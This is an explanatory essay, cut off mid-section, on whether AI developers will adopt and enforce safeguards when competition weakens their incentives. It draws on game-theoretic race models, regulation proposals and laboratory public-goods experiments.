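# Can AI safeguards be adopted and enforced when incentives are weak and large-scale change is slow?

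## The question and the argument behind it

An AI safeguard is a technical or organisational measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm from an AI system. Before release, a company can have a "red team" attack its model as a criminal would and record what they got it to do. The company can vet users so that only people it has reason to trust can use the riskiest functions. Once the model is in use, the company can run automated tools that continuously track what the model does and limit its behaviour when something looks wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of research on general-purpose AI, describes all of these and a few dozen related practices.

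Safeguards exist, but it is less clear whether every company whose systems could do serious harm will adopt them and keep them once they become inconvenient. The doubt mostly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three steps as one: inventing a safeguard, getting companies to adopt it, and enforcing it. For red-teaming, invention means working out how to attack a model to find the flaws that matter, and this work is unfinished. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that red teams often miss flaws, especially when they have little access or few resources, and that researchers doubt whether the results are reproducible. Adoption means that a company tests a particular model, even when its release is behind schedule. Enforcement means that someone outside the company can find out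 whether the testing happened and impose a consequence if it didn't. Enforcement is especially weak in AI. According to the same report, there is no established way to check, before release, a developer's own decision that the remaining risk is acceptable.

An argument about incentives concerns adoption and enforcement. Better research helps only indirectly, by making the safeguard cheaper or a breach easier to spot.

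### The four premises

The case for doubt comes down to this:

1. A safeguard costs its adopter time, money or capability, while most of its benefit goes to others.
2. A developer that adopts it alone loses ground to rivals.
3. Lasting adoption therefore needs most rivals to move together, under enforcement.
4. Change on that scale is too rare or too slow.

Premise 1 describes what economists call an externality, a cost or benefit of a firm's choice that falls on others rather than the firm. If three extra months of testing prevent a cyberattack on a hospital, the hospital and its patients benefit, while the developer loses three months of revenue.

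Alex Bores gives the plainest version of a common illustration of premise 2 in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*. Company A tests its model for six months. Company B tests for three, launches first and takes customers from A. In the next round A also tests for three months, and the testing period keeps shrinking, to two months and then to one. The two companies are invented, and Bores was arguing for his own bill. He is the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI that was still a bill when he wrote. He also claims that real laboratories are shortening their safety evaluations.

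A and B face a collective action problem, in which all would gain if all acted, but each gains by leaving the action to others. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that companies get little out of this, since they all end up investing less in safety than they would prefer and their positions in the race stay about the same. The payoffs determine whether a company is better off cutting its testing whatever its rival does, or only if it expects the rival to cut too. The remedy depends on which of these is the case.

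Premise 3 depends on the difference between voluntary commitments and mandatory standards. A voluntary commitment is a public promise about safety that no law requires a company to make or keep, like those that leading AI companies gave the White House in 2023. A mandatory standard is a safety requirement that the law imposes on every firm in its scope. Under a mandatory standard, Company B can no longer gain three months by skipping the tests, provided that the law covers B and somebody checks that B complies.

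Enforcement means detecting a breach and imposing a consequence for it, so checking is only half of it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) borrows a fuller test of accountability from political theory. Outsiders must be able to observe what the company does, and a competent body must be able to make the company justify it and impose consequences. Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration as meeting all three conditions for medical devices that use AI, since it reviews devices before sale and can order recalls or withdraw a product's authorisation. For the most capable AI systems, he considers voluntary commitments the governance mechanism actually in operation, and the weakest in design of the six arrangements he compares. He notes that these are one analyst's ratings, and the first laws aimed at frontier developers now complicate this assessment.

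Some people conclude from the premises that safeguards will not take hold, while others draw the weaker conclusion that they will not take hold without outside pressure. Premises 1 to 3 support only the weaker conclusion. Bores accepts all three and infers that the state should set an enforced minimum standard, as he says New York did for data security, where the attorney general can sue a company that fails to protect its customers' data. The stronger conclusion also requires premise 4, which is a claim about politics and history more than about AI companies.

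### Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known support for premise 4 comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, who argued in 1980 that societies tend to miss the moment at which they could control a new technology. An essay in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes his line "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Early on, a government could still control the technology, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control has become expensive and slow.

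*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains why change is slow. The benefits of an innovation tend to arrive at once and go to identifiable people, while the harms tend to be delayed, spread thin and unexpected. Firms, users and politicians therefore acquire an interest in keeping the technology as it is, and regulators end up trying to control products that are already in wide use. A single AI developer with no rivals would still pose Collingridge's dilemma, so the dilemma is a separate obstacle from the collective action problem, and solving one would not solve the other.

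The same article argues that experience disproves the extreme form of the dilemma. Controlling a risk requires knowledge of the harm and the capacity to act, and having more of one does not always mean having less of the other. A new engine still emits familiar pollutants, so regulators can understand the danger early. Nobody could calculate the chance of a rare disaster in nuclear power or civil aviation well, but competent operators ran a limited number of standardised systems and built in many layers of protection.

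The article puts AI in a harder group, with synthetic biology and nanotechnology. These are loosely defined technologies, where one name covers many activities and rules easily miss their target. That seems right for AI as a whole but less so for frontier models, which are more like reactors in that only a few companies can afford to train them. A more worrying qualification is that regulation that lags and then catches up counts as a success only if nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. Many people who worry about advanced AI fear exactly that kind of harm.

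Collingridge thought control was still possible, as Genus and Stirling (2018) show in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. He proposed keeping several technical options open, preferring technologies whose performance tolerates error, and making decisions that people can correct later. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars who cite the dilemma mostly skip these proposals.

### The 2021 canvassing of experts

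The usual reference for how widely informed people share the pessimism is Pew Research Center's *Experts Doubt Ethical AI Design Will Be Broadly Adopted as the Norm* (2021), a joint project with Elon University's Imagining the Internet Center. The organisers emailed invitations to more than 10,000 technologists, business and policy people, academics and activists, most of them in the United States, and 602 replied between June 30 and July 27, 2020. They asked whether, by 2030, most AI systems in use by organisations of all sorts would employ ethical principles "focused primarily on the public good". Of those who replied, 68% said no and 32% said yes.

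The written answers behind the "no" contain most of the four premises. Some respondents thought that the people who build AI have little or no incentive to deal with ethical concerns, and that competition between companies, and between the United States and China, would take priority. Others asked who would enforce any rules, since most AI design is proprietary and hard to inspect. The technology writer Alexandra Samuel extended the point about competition to governments. She wrote that only national rules could stop companies from putting profit ahead of people, but that without international agreements each government will fear handicapping its own firms. Mike Godwin, a former general counsel of the Wikimedia Foundation, expected governments to act slowly, then a public scandal, and then a patchwork of narrow restrictions with free use in the gaps.

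Hopeful respondents also had reasons for their view. Some saw a consensus on principles forming, with the established ethics of biomedicine as a model. Others expected markets and courts to drive out the worst systems, arguing that no technology lasts if it keeps producing results that people reject. Susan Etlinger, an industry analyst, compared the likely path of AI safeguards with that of seatbelts and airbags.

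The 68% figure is weak evidence. Pew Research Center calls the canvassing nonscientific because respondents chose to take part and some may have passed the link to others, so the result does not extend to any wider population. The question also covered every kind of organisation and a very broad idea of ethics, so a respondent could answer no because people disagree about what is ethical, rather than because of costs or rivals. Pew Research Center reports that many respondents did raise this disagreement. They also answered more than two years before ChatGPT was released and before any law on frontier AI existed, so they were guessing at the political response, part of which is now on record.

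### Private reasons to pay for safety

The quickest way to resist the argument is to deny premise 1. Perhaps safety is profitable for the company that provides it, because customers, insurers, courts or staff make it so.

Customers are the case with the most theory behind it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms. A travel agency, say, puts the provider's chatbot on its website, the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about a cancellation, and the agency's reputation suffers. More safety training makes such accidents rarer. The agency will therefore pay for it, either by training the model further on its own data or through a higher fee to the provider. If the provider has done little, the agency adds safety data until the total reaches

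(β × b × A / λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here b measures the accident costs that more training could remove, A is how strongly the agency's profit depends on its costs, λ is the price of one more unit of data, and β is how quickly accidents fall as data accumulate. When b is higher, the agency buys more safety even without a regulator.

Competition helps, up to a point. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others, so the agencies together generally buy more safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. This is close to the reverse of premise 2. However, more competition also reduces the agencies' profits, which can lower total spending on safety. But the provider, which corresponds to a frontier developer in the model, may invest too little because it receives only a bargained share of what its safety work is worth to its customers.

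Another limit is that b counts only harm that comes back to the agency as lost reputation or a penalty, so harm to people who never dealt with the agency may not be included at all. Tsoy also leaves catastrophic risk out of the model.

Insurers could in principle catch some of the risks that customers miss, since an insurer that has to cover the damage has a reason to demand precautions. The idea comes up in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, in which researchers put a series of questionnaires to a panel of 272 experts. One panellist proposed that developers form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its policyholders, and use it to set minimum standards and police one another. Another comment was that developers will want to avoid an AI version of the Three Mile Island reactor accident because of the backlash it would bring. The study did not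 test these suggestions.

Courts work more directly, because an award of damages makes the developer bear the victim's loss, which removes the externality in that case. But the victim has to trace the harm to a particular company, and no company can pay more than it owns. Developers also depend on skilled staff, who can quit, refuse work or talk to outsiders. Talking to outsiders matters because so much AI development happens out of public view, which is why some governance frameworks protect whistleblowers, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

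These replies are plausible. Even *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which is about the worst case, accepts that liability, coordination and the value of a reliable product can keep competition from eroding safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) is more doubtful. It accepts that companies may have a profit motive to build safe AI if the market or the fear of costly regulation demands it, but warns that fierce competition may distort their calculations. The replies look strongest for frequent, visible failures that annoy paying customers and weakest for rare, enormous harms to people who aren't customers. Two of the forces they cite, lawsuits and the fear of regulation, are also forms of outside pressure, so anyone who relies on them answers the strong conclusion but concedes the weak one.

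### Which evidence tests which premise

Formal models are good at separating premises 1 and 2, which is hard to do by watching companies, because a firm that ignores harm to others and a firm that fears its rival both look hasty. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), for instance, splits the racing problem into impatience, the hazard that falls on others, and the contest itself. But a model cannot show that real companies behave as it assumes. Experiments provide slightly more direct evidence on premise 2. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the option called Unsafe, though company boards may behave differently from players in a laboratory game. For premises 3 and 4, the natural evidence is the history of other industries, which shows how often firms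 have moved together and how long it took, but not whether AI is similar enough. Audits of AI companies' promises, and the companies' conduct when a promise becomes expensive to keep, bear on the weak conclusion because they show what voluntary commitments achieve by themselves. The first AI safety laws and lawsuits bear on enforcement, but they are so new that they are better evidence of whether legislatures will act than of whether the rules work.

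## Models of competition between AI developers

Economists test arguments like this one by writing down a game, which lists the players, their choices, and what each player gets from every combination of choices. A small invented example shows how much premises 1 to 3 depend on a few numbers.

Suppose two developers are racing to build the same kind of AI system. Each chooses Safe, which means running its full safety programme, or Fast, which means skipping part of it. The winner gets a prize worth 100. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning, but a developer that goes Fast alone wins 80% of the time. Going Fast also creates a risk of a serious accident. The first developer to go Fast adds 20 percentage points of risk, and the second adds only 5 more, since most of the danger is already there. If an accident happens, each developer loses L, no matter who caused it.

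A developer's expected payoff is its chance of winning times 100, minus the chance of an accident times L. Two Safe developers get 50 each. A lone Fast developer gets 80 − 0.2L and its Safe rival gets 20 − 0.2L, because an accident hurts both developers. Two Fast developers get 50 − 0.25L each.

| Choices | L = 100 | L = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 50 each | 50 each |
| One Fast, one Safe | 60 for Fast, 0 for Safe | 40 for Fast, −20 for Safe |
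| Both Fast | 25 each | 0 each |

When L is 100, a developer does better by choosing Fast, whether its rival is Safe (60 rather than 50) or Fast (25 rather than 0). Both developers therefore choose Fast and get 25 each, although they would get 50 each if both chose Safe. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does better by skipping the safeguard whatever its rival does, but both would be better off if neither skipped it.

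When L is 200, the best reply to a Safe rival is Safe (50 beats 40), while the best reply to a Fast rival is still Fast (0 beats −20). This is an assurance game, in which each developer wants to do what it expects the other to do. It is now stable for both to choose Safe or for both to choose Fast. A developer does better by choosing Safe only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. At L = 400, that threshold falls to one in six.

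The prisoner's dilemma turns into an assurance game at L = 150. Above L = 600, each developer does best by choosing Safe even if its rival chooses Fast, so neither has an incentive to choose Fast.

L reflects Premise 1 because it counts only the developer's own loss. If an accident would mean a loss of 10,000 for the public and 100 for the developer, L is 100. The 80% chance of winning by going Fast alone represents Premise 2. If that chance were only 60%, the game would already be an assurance game at L = 100. Premise 3 holds fully only in the prisoner's dilemma, where a promise to go Safe is worthless unless somebody punishes a breach. In an assurance game, a developer that can see its rival is Safe has no reason to cheat.

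People disagree about which game AI developers are in. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the view that developers face a prisoner's dilemma in the contest for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work about as well as people. It argues that supporters of racing underestimate the risks, may overestimate the prize, and overlook that racing makes opponents more likely to race. It also cautions against putting much weight on the specific numbers in such tables, since only their order matters. But the numbers determine the order, as the change from L = 100 to L = 200 shows.

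### Adding a penalty

Suppose L is 100 again, and a regulator now punishes developers for going Fast. The expected penalty is the chance that the regulator detects and punishes a breach, multiplied by the size of the punishment. It reduces only the payoffs for going Fast. Once it exceeds 10, a developer does better by going Safe if its rival does, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. Once it exceeds 25, Safe is the best choice whatever the rival does.

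Detection is rarely certain, so the fine usually has to be larger than these numbers. If the regulator catches one breach in four, the fine has to exceed 100, the whole prize, to push the expected penalty above 25. If it catches one in twenty, the fine has to exceed 500. A fine below 25 can't make Safe the best reply to a Fast rival even if the regulator catches every breach, which matters for any law that caps its fines well below what a developer expects to gain.

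An expected penalty between 10 and 25 makes Safe worthwhile for a developer that trusts its rival to choose Safe too. A moderate fine could therefore lead developers to choose Safe if they also have good information about their rivals, but it can't do so by itself.

### The number of rivals

Most later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, each team has a capability (how quickly it could build the system without precautions) and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

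In the harshest case, losing the race is as bad as a disaster and every team knows the others' capabilities. If the leading team is ahead by 0.3 and sets its safety level at 0.5, the second team can win with a level just below 0.2, and a nearly 20% chance of success is better than none. The second team has the same incentive whenever the leader's level is above 0.3. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.3, the size of its lead, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

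Extra teams raise the risk of disaster because they narrow the leader's advantage. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, going from two teams to five cuts the average gap between the top two from one-third to one-sixth and raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 83%. Hostility also raises the risk, since a team that wouldn't mind a rival succeeding safely has less reason to cut corners.

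Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also reported, to their surprise, that danger grew as teams learned more about their own and one another's capabilities. In the example, the second team can work out exactly how much safety it has to give up to win, which it couldn't do without knowing how close the race is.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe. In this model, if more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger part of the total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

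When the number of firms in the model exceeds a critical level, they also keep racing even though they expect to lose from reaching AGI. The same thing happens in the invented game at L = 400. Two Fast developers each expect to lose 50, but one that switches to Safe alone expects to lose 60, because it gives up most of its chance at the prize and still suffers if there is an accident. Wioletta Dziuda gives the same explanation in the account of the paper by UChicago Harris (2026), her public policy school. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

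In this model, extra money or computing power always speeds up AGI development, but in a market with few firms it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend part of it on safety. This complicates proposals to slow the race by rationing computing power.

The result most relevant to premise 2 is that, according to UChicago Harris, if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down in response, and everyone can end up better off. So a developer that adopts a safeguard alone doesn't necessarily lose by it. The invented game suggests that this depends on L. If a developer visibly locks itself into Safe, its rival's best reply is Safe at L = 200 but Fast at L = 100. A commitment isn't convincing, though, if the company can drop it when it becomes expensive.

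### Stopping when the rival can see it

The 5 extra points of risk from the second Fast developer affect which choice is best in the invented game. If the second Fast developer added a full 20 points, as the first does, Safe would be the best choice against any rival once L passed 150, and there would be no assurance game. If the second added nothing, a developer facing a Fast rival would compare 20 − 0.2L for Safe with 50 − 0.2L for Fast. The L terms cancel, so Fast would be better by 30 however severe the accident.

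Tan's model in *The Suicide Region* has a similarly bleak result. Coming second in the race is so damaging that waiting loses its value, although standard investment theory advises waiting when a mistake could be very expensive. In another version of the paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players who all share the catastrophe race as if the risk weren't there, contrary to the common intuition that a large enough disaster must eventually restrain them.

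In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) get a more hopeful result, although they too assume that a second racer adds no risk. In their model, two firms keep advancing their technology until each decides to stop for good. The chance of a disaster that ends all profits depends only on how advanced the leading firm is. Once both firms have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have already built.

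A firm deciding whether to continue development weighs the growth in its profits against the risk of losing everything. If another month of development would permanently raise its profits by 3% and carries a 2% chance of losing everything, the firm continues. If the gain falls to 1% while the risk stays at 2%, it would rather stop, provided its rival does too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when firms can immediately see each other stop, the technology never goes beyond the point where the risk catches up with the gain, calculated as if the rival stood still. A firm at that point knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and want to stop as well. Competition still carries the technology at least as far as a monopolist would take it, and often further.

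Whether the firms stop depends on how quickly each learns that the other has stopped. If the news travels slowly, a firm that stops alone may gain nothing, because its rival keeps going and the disaster can still happen. If it is slow enough, there are equilibria (outcomes in which no firm gains by changing its own plan) where neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. When news travels fast, every equilibrium ends in a stop, with some overshoot because each firm would prefer to stop second.

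Fudenberg and Koh also examine the separate effect of trust. In their setting, two sensible firms would both like to stop immediately, but each suspects that its rival may be a "crazy type" that will never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms could either stop at once or race to disaster. Improving monitoring can at first make things worse, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait before stopping itself. Very fast detection removes this problem.

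This is compatible with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's finding that information increases danger, because the information is different. Knowing how close a rival is helps a team calculate how much safety to sacrifice, while a firm that knows its rival has stopped has a reason to stop too. So an inspection scheme that reports on compliance but keeps capabilities confidential looks better than general openness, if anyone can design one.

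Fudenberg and Koh begin with a public exchange that fits an assurance game. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Such remarks are weak evidence about the companies' real payoffs, since a company gives up nothing by favouring a pause it considers unlikely. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer a pause by everyone to no pause at all, but it would most prefer to continue while the others paused.

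### When it pays to be second

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes a market in which being slower can be an advantage, contrary to the assumption in Premise 2 that it is a disadvantage.

In one model, two firms each have an AI product that may be unsafe. A firm alone in the market earns 1 per period from a safe product, while an unsafe product causes an accident that the firm has to pay for. Each firm can release its product in the first period, which reveals whether it is safe, or test it internally during that period and release it in the second if the tests find nothing wrong. A firm that releases a safe product first keeps more than half the market when its rival enters. The two products tend to share flaws because AI companies build on similar methods.

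Suppose first that the tests are perfect. Each product has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and an accident costs the firm 4.5. Releasing immediately loses 0.1 on average in the first period (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4.5), so the two firms together would do best to wait. But going first wins market share in the second period. If that period counts as much as the first and the correlation between the products' risks is 0.5, the expected gain from going first is 0.72 times the amount by which the first mover's share exceeds one half.

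If the first mover keeps 70% of the market, the gain is 0.144, which exceeds 0.1. Each firm therefore releases early whatever the other does, and the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. With a 60% share, the gain is only 0.072. A firm would then wait if its rival waits but release early if its rival does, because two early entrants split the first-period loss. Choi and colleagues call this assurance game a race driven by the fear of missing out. With a 55% share, the gain is 0.036, and neither firm releases early.

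When tests are imperfect, a firm learns something from a rival's launch that it couldn't learn internally. If the two products share all their flaws, the launch gives the firm that waited a perfect safety test without having to release its own product. Each firm would therefore like the other to go first. When internal tests are weak, this can lead to only one firm releasing early, or neither, even though they would earn more together if both did. Choi and colleagues find that as the products become more likely to be unsafe, the market moves from a race to the bottom, through a range with too few early releases, to a point where neither firm would release early anyway.

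So premise 2 holds only when the first mover has a strong advantage, and it weakens when a company can learn from others' mistakes. This is limited reassurance, because the company that waits learns only after an accident has happened. Choi and colleagues also assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product without further damage. If it couldn't, the first firm would learn of the danger too late to protect itself. The model fits a chatbot that gives bad legal advice much better than the loss of control over a very capable system.

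Choi and colleagues consider liability as one remedy. For a firm without rivals, the ideal liability is the total harm divided by one plus the ratio of consumers' benefit to the firm's profit. If an accident would cost society 90 and consumers gain twice as much as the firm earns, the firm should pay 30. Making it pay the full 90 would cause it to wait too long before release, because it doesn't collect the full benefits of a good product. With two firms, this rule aligns only the firms' joint interests with society's. The first-mover advantage can still make them release too early, so Choi and colleagues see a case for direct regulation based on risk assessments.

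### Standards, delays, taxes and promises

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) compares remedies directly. The paper has not been peer-reviewed and Qi calls it preliminary, so its exact numbers deserve little weight, but the mechanism is interesting.

In Qi's analysis, two competing firms each develop an AI model whose quality rises quickly at first and then more slowly. Harm to society falls as quality rises. In the main example, the first firm to release gets 70% of the market. Each firm would like to wait for a better product but fears that the other will release just before it does, so both release very early. Qi works out when the firms would release under each policy and what society would gain or lose.

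| Policy | Release time | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.38 | −0.587 |
| Mandatory delay of half that time | 0.38 | −1.144 |
| Safety tax equal to the harm | 0.78 | 0.109 |
| Credible voluntary commitments | 2.40 | 0.702 |
| Minimum quality standard | 2.64 | 0.705 |

The minimum standard works best because it stops firms from releasing a poor product early. The tax makes firms pay for the harm, but they still rush to gain market share, so the tax closes only 54% of the gap between the outcome with no rule and the ideal outcome.

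The mandatory delay is worse than no delay. In Qi's version, a waiting period starts when a firm announces that its model is finished, and the firm can't change the model during that period. Firms respond by announcing earlier. They release at the same time as they would without the delay, but the model's quality falls from about 0.32 to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Qi acknowledges that the delay would raise quality if firms could keep improving the model during the waiting period. This suggests that legislators should let developers fix problems found during a review.

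Voluntary commitments come surprisingly close to the ideal in Qi's model, but only if they are credible, meaning that a firm that has made one can't release early. Otherwise, firms ignore them and release at 0.38 as before. Qi assumes credibility, which is most of what is in dispute, and the model doesn't explain how real companies could achieve it.

Qi's assumption that a fully developed AI model causes no harm is also open to question. It suits a product whose harm comes from bugs, but a frontier model can become more dangerous as it becomes more capable, because it can then help a criminal more effectively. Extra development time doesn't necessarily make such a model safer.

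*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) does include the punishment that makes a promise credible. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing well rather than calculate the best move. Its model of the AI race comes from *To regulate or not* (2019). Developers need many rounds of work to win a large prize. Safe work is slower and costs more, while unsafe work may end in a disaster that wipes out the unsafe developer's own gains.

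The model has three zones, depending on how much faster unsafe work is and on the chance of disaster. If unsafe work is 50% faster, safe work spreads without any help when the chance of disaster is above about 78%. Below about 33%, unsafe work spreads, and the players are collectively better off because the technology arrives sooner. Between these figures, unsafe work spreads even though everyone would be better off if all worked safely.

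Only the middle zone needs a remedy, and a regulator may not know which zone applies. Punishing all unsafe work would help in the middle zone but suppress useful risk-taking when the danger is low. Han and colleagues therefore let developers choose whether to promise safe work before the race starts. Developers who refuse can work as they like, but if they promise and then cheat, the other party or an outside institution imposes a sanction that slows them down.

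Refusing to promise has a drawback, though, because the careful players work unsafely with anyone who refuses. A developer that wants its rival to slow down therefore has to promise, and it can then be punished for breaking its promise. Han and colleagues find that this arrangement gives good results in all three zones when the race is short, but that promises without enforcement aren't enough.

The result supports the weak conclusion from the four premises, that safeguards need outside pressure, and shows that this pressure need not be a rule for everyone. But the argument against punishing non-signers relies on the assumption that disasters hurt only the developer that took the risk. If an accident also harms the public, as in premise 1, the zone in which unsafe work is good for everyone shrinks and may vanish. The zone in which safety spreads by itself also disappears as the number of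 competing developers grows.

### A weak rule in the wrong place

A safety law that is too weak can also make AI less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a supply chain instead of a race. One company develops a general-purpose model, and a specialist company adapts it for a use such as medical screening. Both can spend money on safety, and customers pay more for a safer product. The two companies share the revenue in proportions they agree in advance.

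In the simplest example, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the two companies split revenue equally and there is no regulation, the developer raises safety to 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.5. Each makes a profit of about 0.19.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49, which it already exceeds. The developer can then spend nothing on safety, because the specialist will have to do all the work needed to comply. The specialist still makes a profit of about 0.005, so it stays in business. The developer's profit rises to about 0.25, and the product becomes slightly less safe than it was without the rule.

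The fall from 0.5 to 0.49 is trivial, but shifting the whole burden onto the specialist is a much larger change. Laufer and colleagues prove that in every version of their simple model where both companies share the revenue, some weak rule of this kind backfires. A safety floor at or above the level the market already provides can't backfire in this way.

Rules for both companies do far better. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the specialist has to bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than it did without regulation. A simple agreement between them wouldn't achieve this, because once the developer had spent its share, the specialist would save money by adding less than it promised. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may explain why some companies openly ask for regulation. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita makes a similar suggestion about companies in a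 race, according to UChicago Harris. Neither model rules out the cynical explanation that a company asks for rules because its smaller rivals can't afford to comply.

The backfiring result doesn't hold in every model. In Tsoy's model of a similar supply chain, rules for the provider's customers lead the provider to invest more in safety. The results seem to differ because Tsoy's provider bargains for a share of the money its safety work saves customers, so a stricter rule for customers makes that work more valuable to the provider. Laufer and colleagues divide only the revenue, so their developer gains nothing by lowering the specialist's costs. Whether a weak rule for customers helps or hurts would therefore depend on how real AI companies write their contracts.

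### The missing numbers

All these results depend on quantities that nobody has measured. The most important is L, the developer's own loss from an accident. No frontier developer has caused an accident on the scale these models assume, so there is no record to estimate L from. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives a reason to think L is large: many of the worst risks of advanced AI may fall first on its developers and immediate users, whereas nuclear powers are less exposed to accidents with their own weapons. But bankruptcy limits the financial part of L. If winning the race is worth about as much as the whole company, its shareholders can't lose 600 in pursuit of a prize of 100. L could be that large only if the people in charge also cared about something besides the company's value, such as their own lives.

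Developers that know L still have to judge the chance of an accident. In the invented game, Safe becomes the best reply to a Safe rival when the accident risk from going Fast alone, multiplied by L, exceeds 30. At L = 200, a risk of 20 percentage points is enough, but a developer that believes the risk is 10 points will go Fast even if it is certain that its rival is Safe. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the danger at every stage of the technology, so their model leaves out this problem. Real developers disagree about the danger, and those that think it is lowest have the most reason to race.

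The value of an early lead in AI is also uncertain. Choi and colleagues write that a lead might last because user data improves the product, AI systems help build their successors, and customers find it inconvenient to switch. They also cite research suggesting that the data advantage can be small when rivals can get the same data or when extra data soon stops helping. In their example, raising the first mover's market share from 55% to 70% was enough to make patient firms reckless, and nobody can currently measure the first mover's advantage that precisely.

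The chance of detection probably differs from one safeguard to another. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but it is much harder for them to see whether it ran an internal test carefully. Most of the competition models leave this out by treating a promise as either credible or not. Fudenberg and Koh vary the speed of detection but don't estimate it. A proof that an outcome is stable also doesn't show that executives would reach it.

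## Laboratory experiments on cooperation and sanctions

Experimenters can have people play games like these and pay them according to their choices. The usual version is a public goods game, in which each member of a group can keep some money or pay it into a fund that benefits everyone, including members who pay nothing. Paying in resembles adopting a safeguard under premise 1, because the payer bears the full cost and gets only part of the benefit.

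### Paying to punish

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), 112 students played in groups of four. They played ten rounds in which they could punish and ten in which they could not, and earned about $34 each for two hours. Each student received 20 tokens per round, and every token put into a shared fund paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members. A contributor therefore lost 0.6 tokens on each token contributed, while the other three members gained 1.2 tokens in total.

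In the rounds with punishment, each member saw what the others had contributed and could pay to reduce another member's earnings. One punishment point took away 10% of the target's earnings for that round. The first point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points against the same person cost 30. Someone who cared only about money would never pay for this, so a group of such people should contribute nothing whether or not punishment was possible.

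| Final round | Average contribution, no punishment | Average contribution, punishment | Gave nothing, no punishment | Gave nothing, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same four members throughout | 3.2 | 18.2 | 53% | 0% |
| New groups every round | 1.9 | 12.3 | 75% | 8% |

Members punished people more the further their contributions fell below the others' average. In the stable groups, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than that average received 6.8 punishment points on average, losing about two-thirds of that round's earnings. After being punished, people in those groups gave more in the next round 89% of the time. The threat of punishment also raised contributions by itself. When students who had started without punishment moved to the rounds that allowed it, their contributions jumped in the first of those rounds, before anyone had punished anybody.

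In the first round, groups with punishment earned about 40% less than groups without it. The stable groups with punishment were ahead by the fourth round, and the reshuffled groups by the ninth. In a trial of only three rounds, punishment would have looked like a failure in both types of group.

This experiment is good evidence for premise 3. Many students began by contributing voluntarily, but without enforcement their goodwill didn't last ten rounds. However, detection was free and certain because every contribution appeared on the other members' screens, whereas AI developers can't see a rival's internal tests. Fehr and Gächter think anger drove the punishment. They asked 33 other people to imagine meeting someone who had given almost nothing to a generous group, and the median rating for anger was 6 out of 7. A regulator can impose sanctions without being angry, but it needs staff and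 a budget to do so.

### Choosing to live under sanctions

Participants in Fehr and Gächter's experiment could not choose whether to be subject to punishment, whereas companies can lobby against a regulator or move away from it. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach gave people that choice in a 2006 experiment published in *Science*. They put 84 participants into seven groups of 12 for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, each participant joined either a community with sanctions or one without. Each community had a fund that multiplied its members' contributions by 1.6 and divided the result among them. In the community with sanctions, a member could spend one token to take three from another member or to give another member one.

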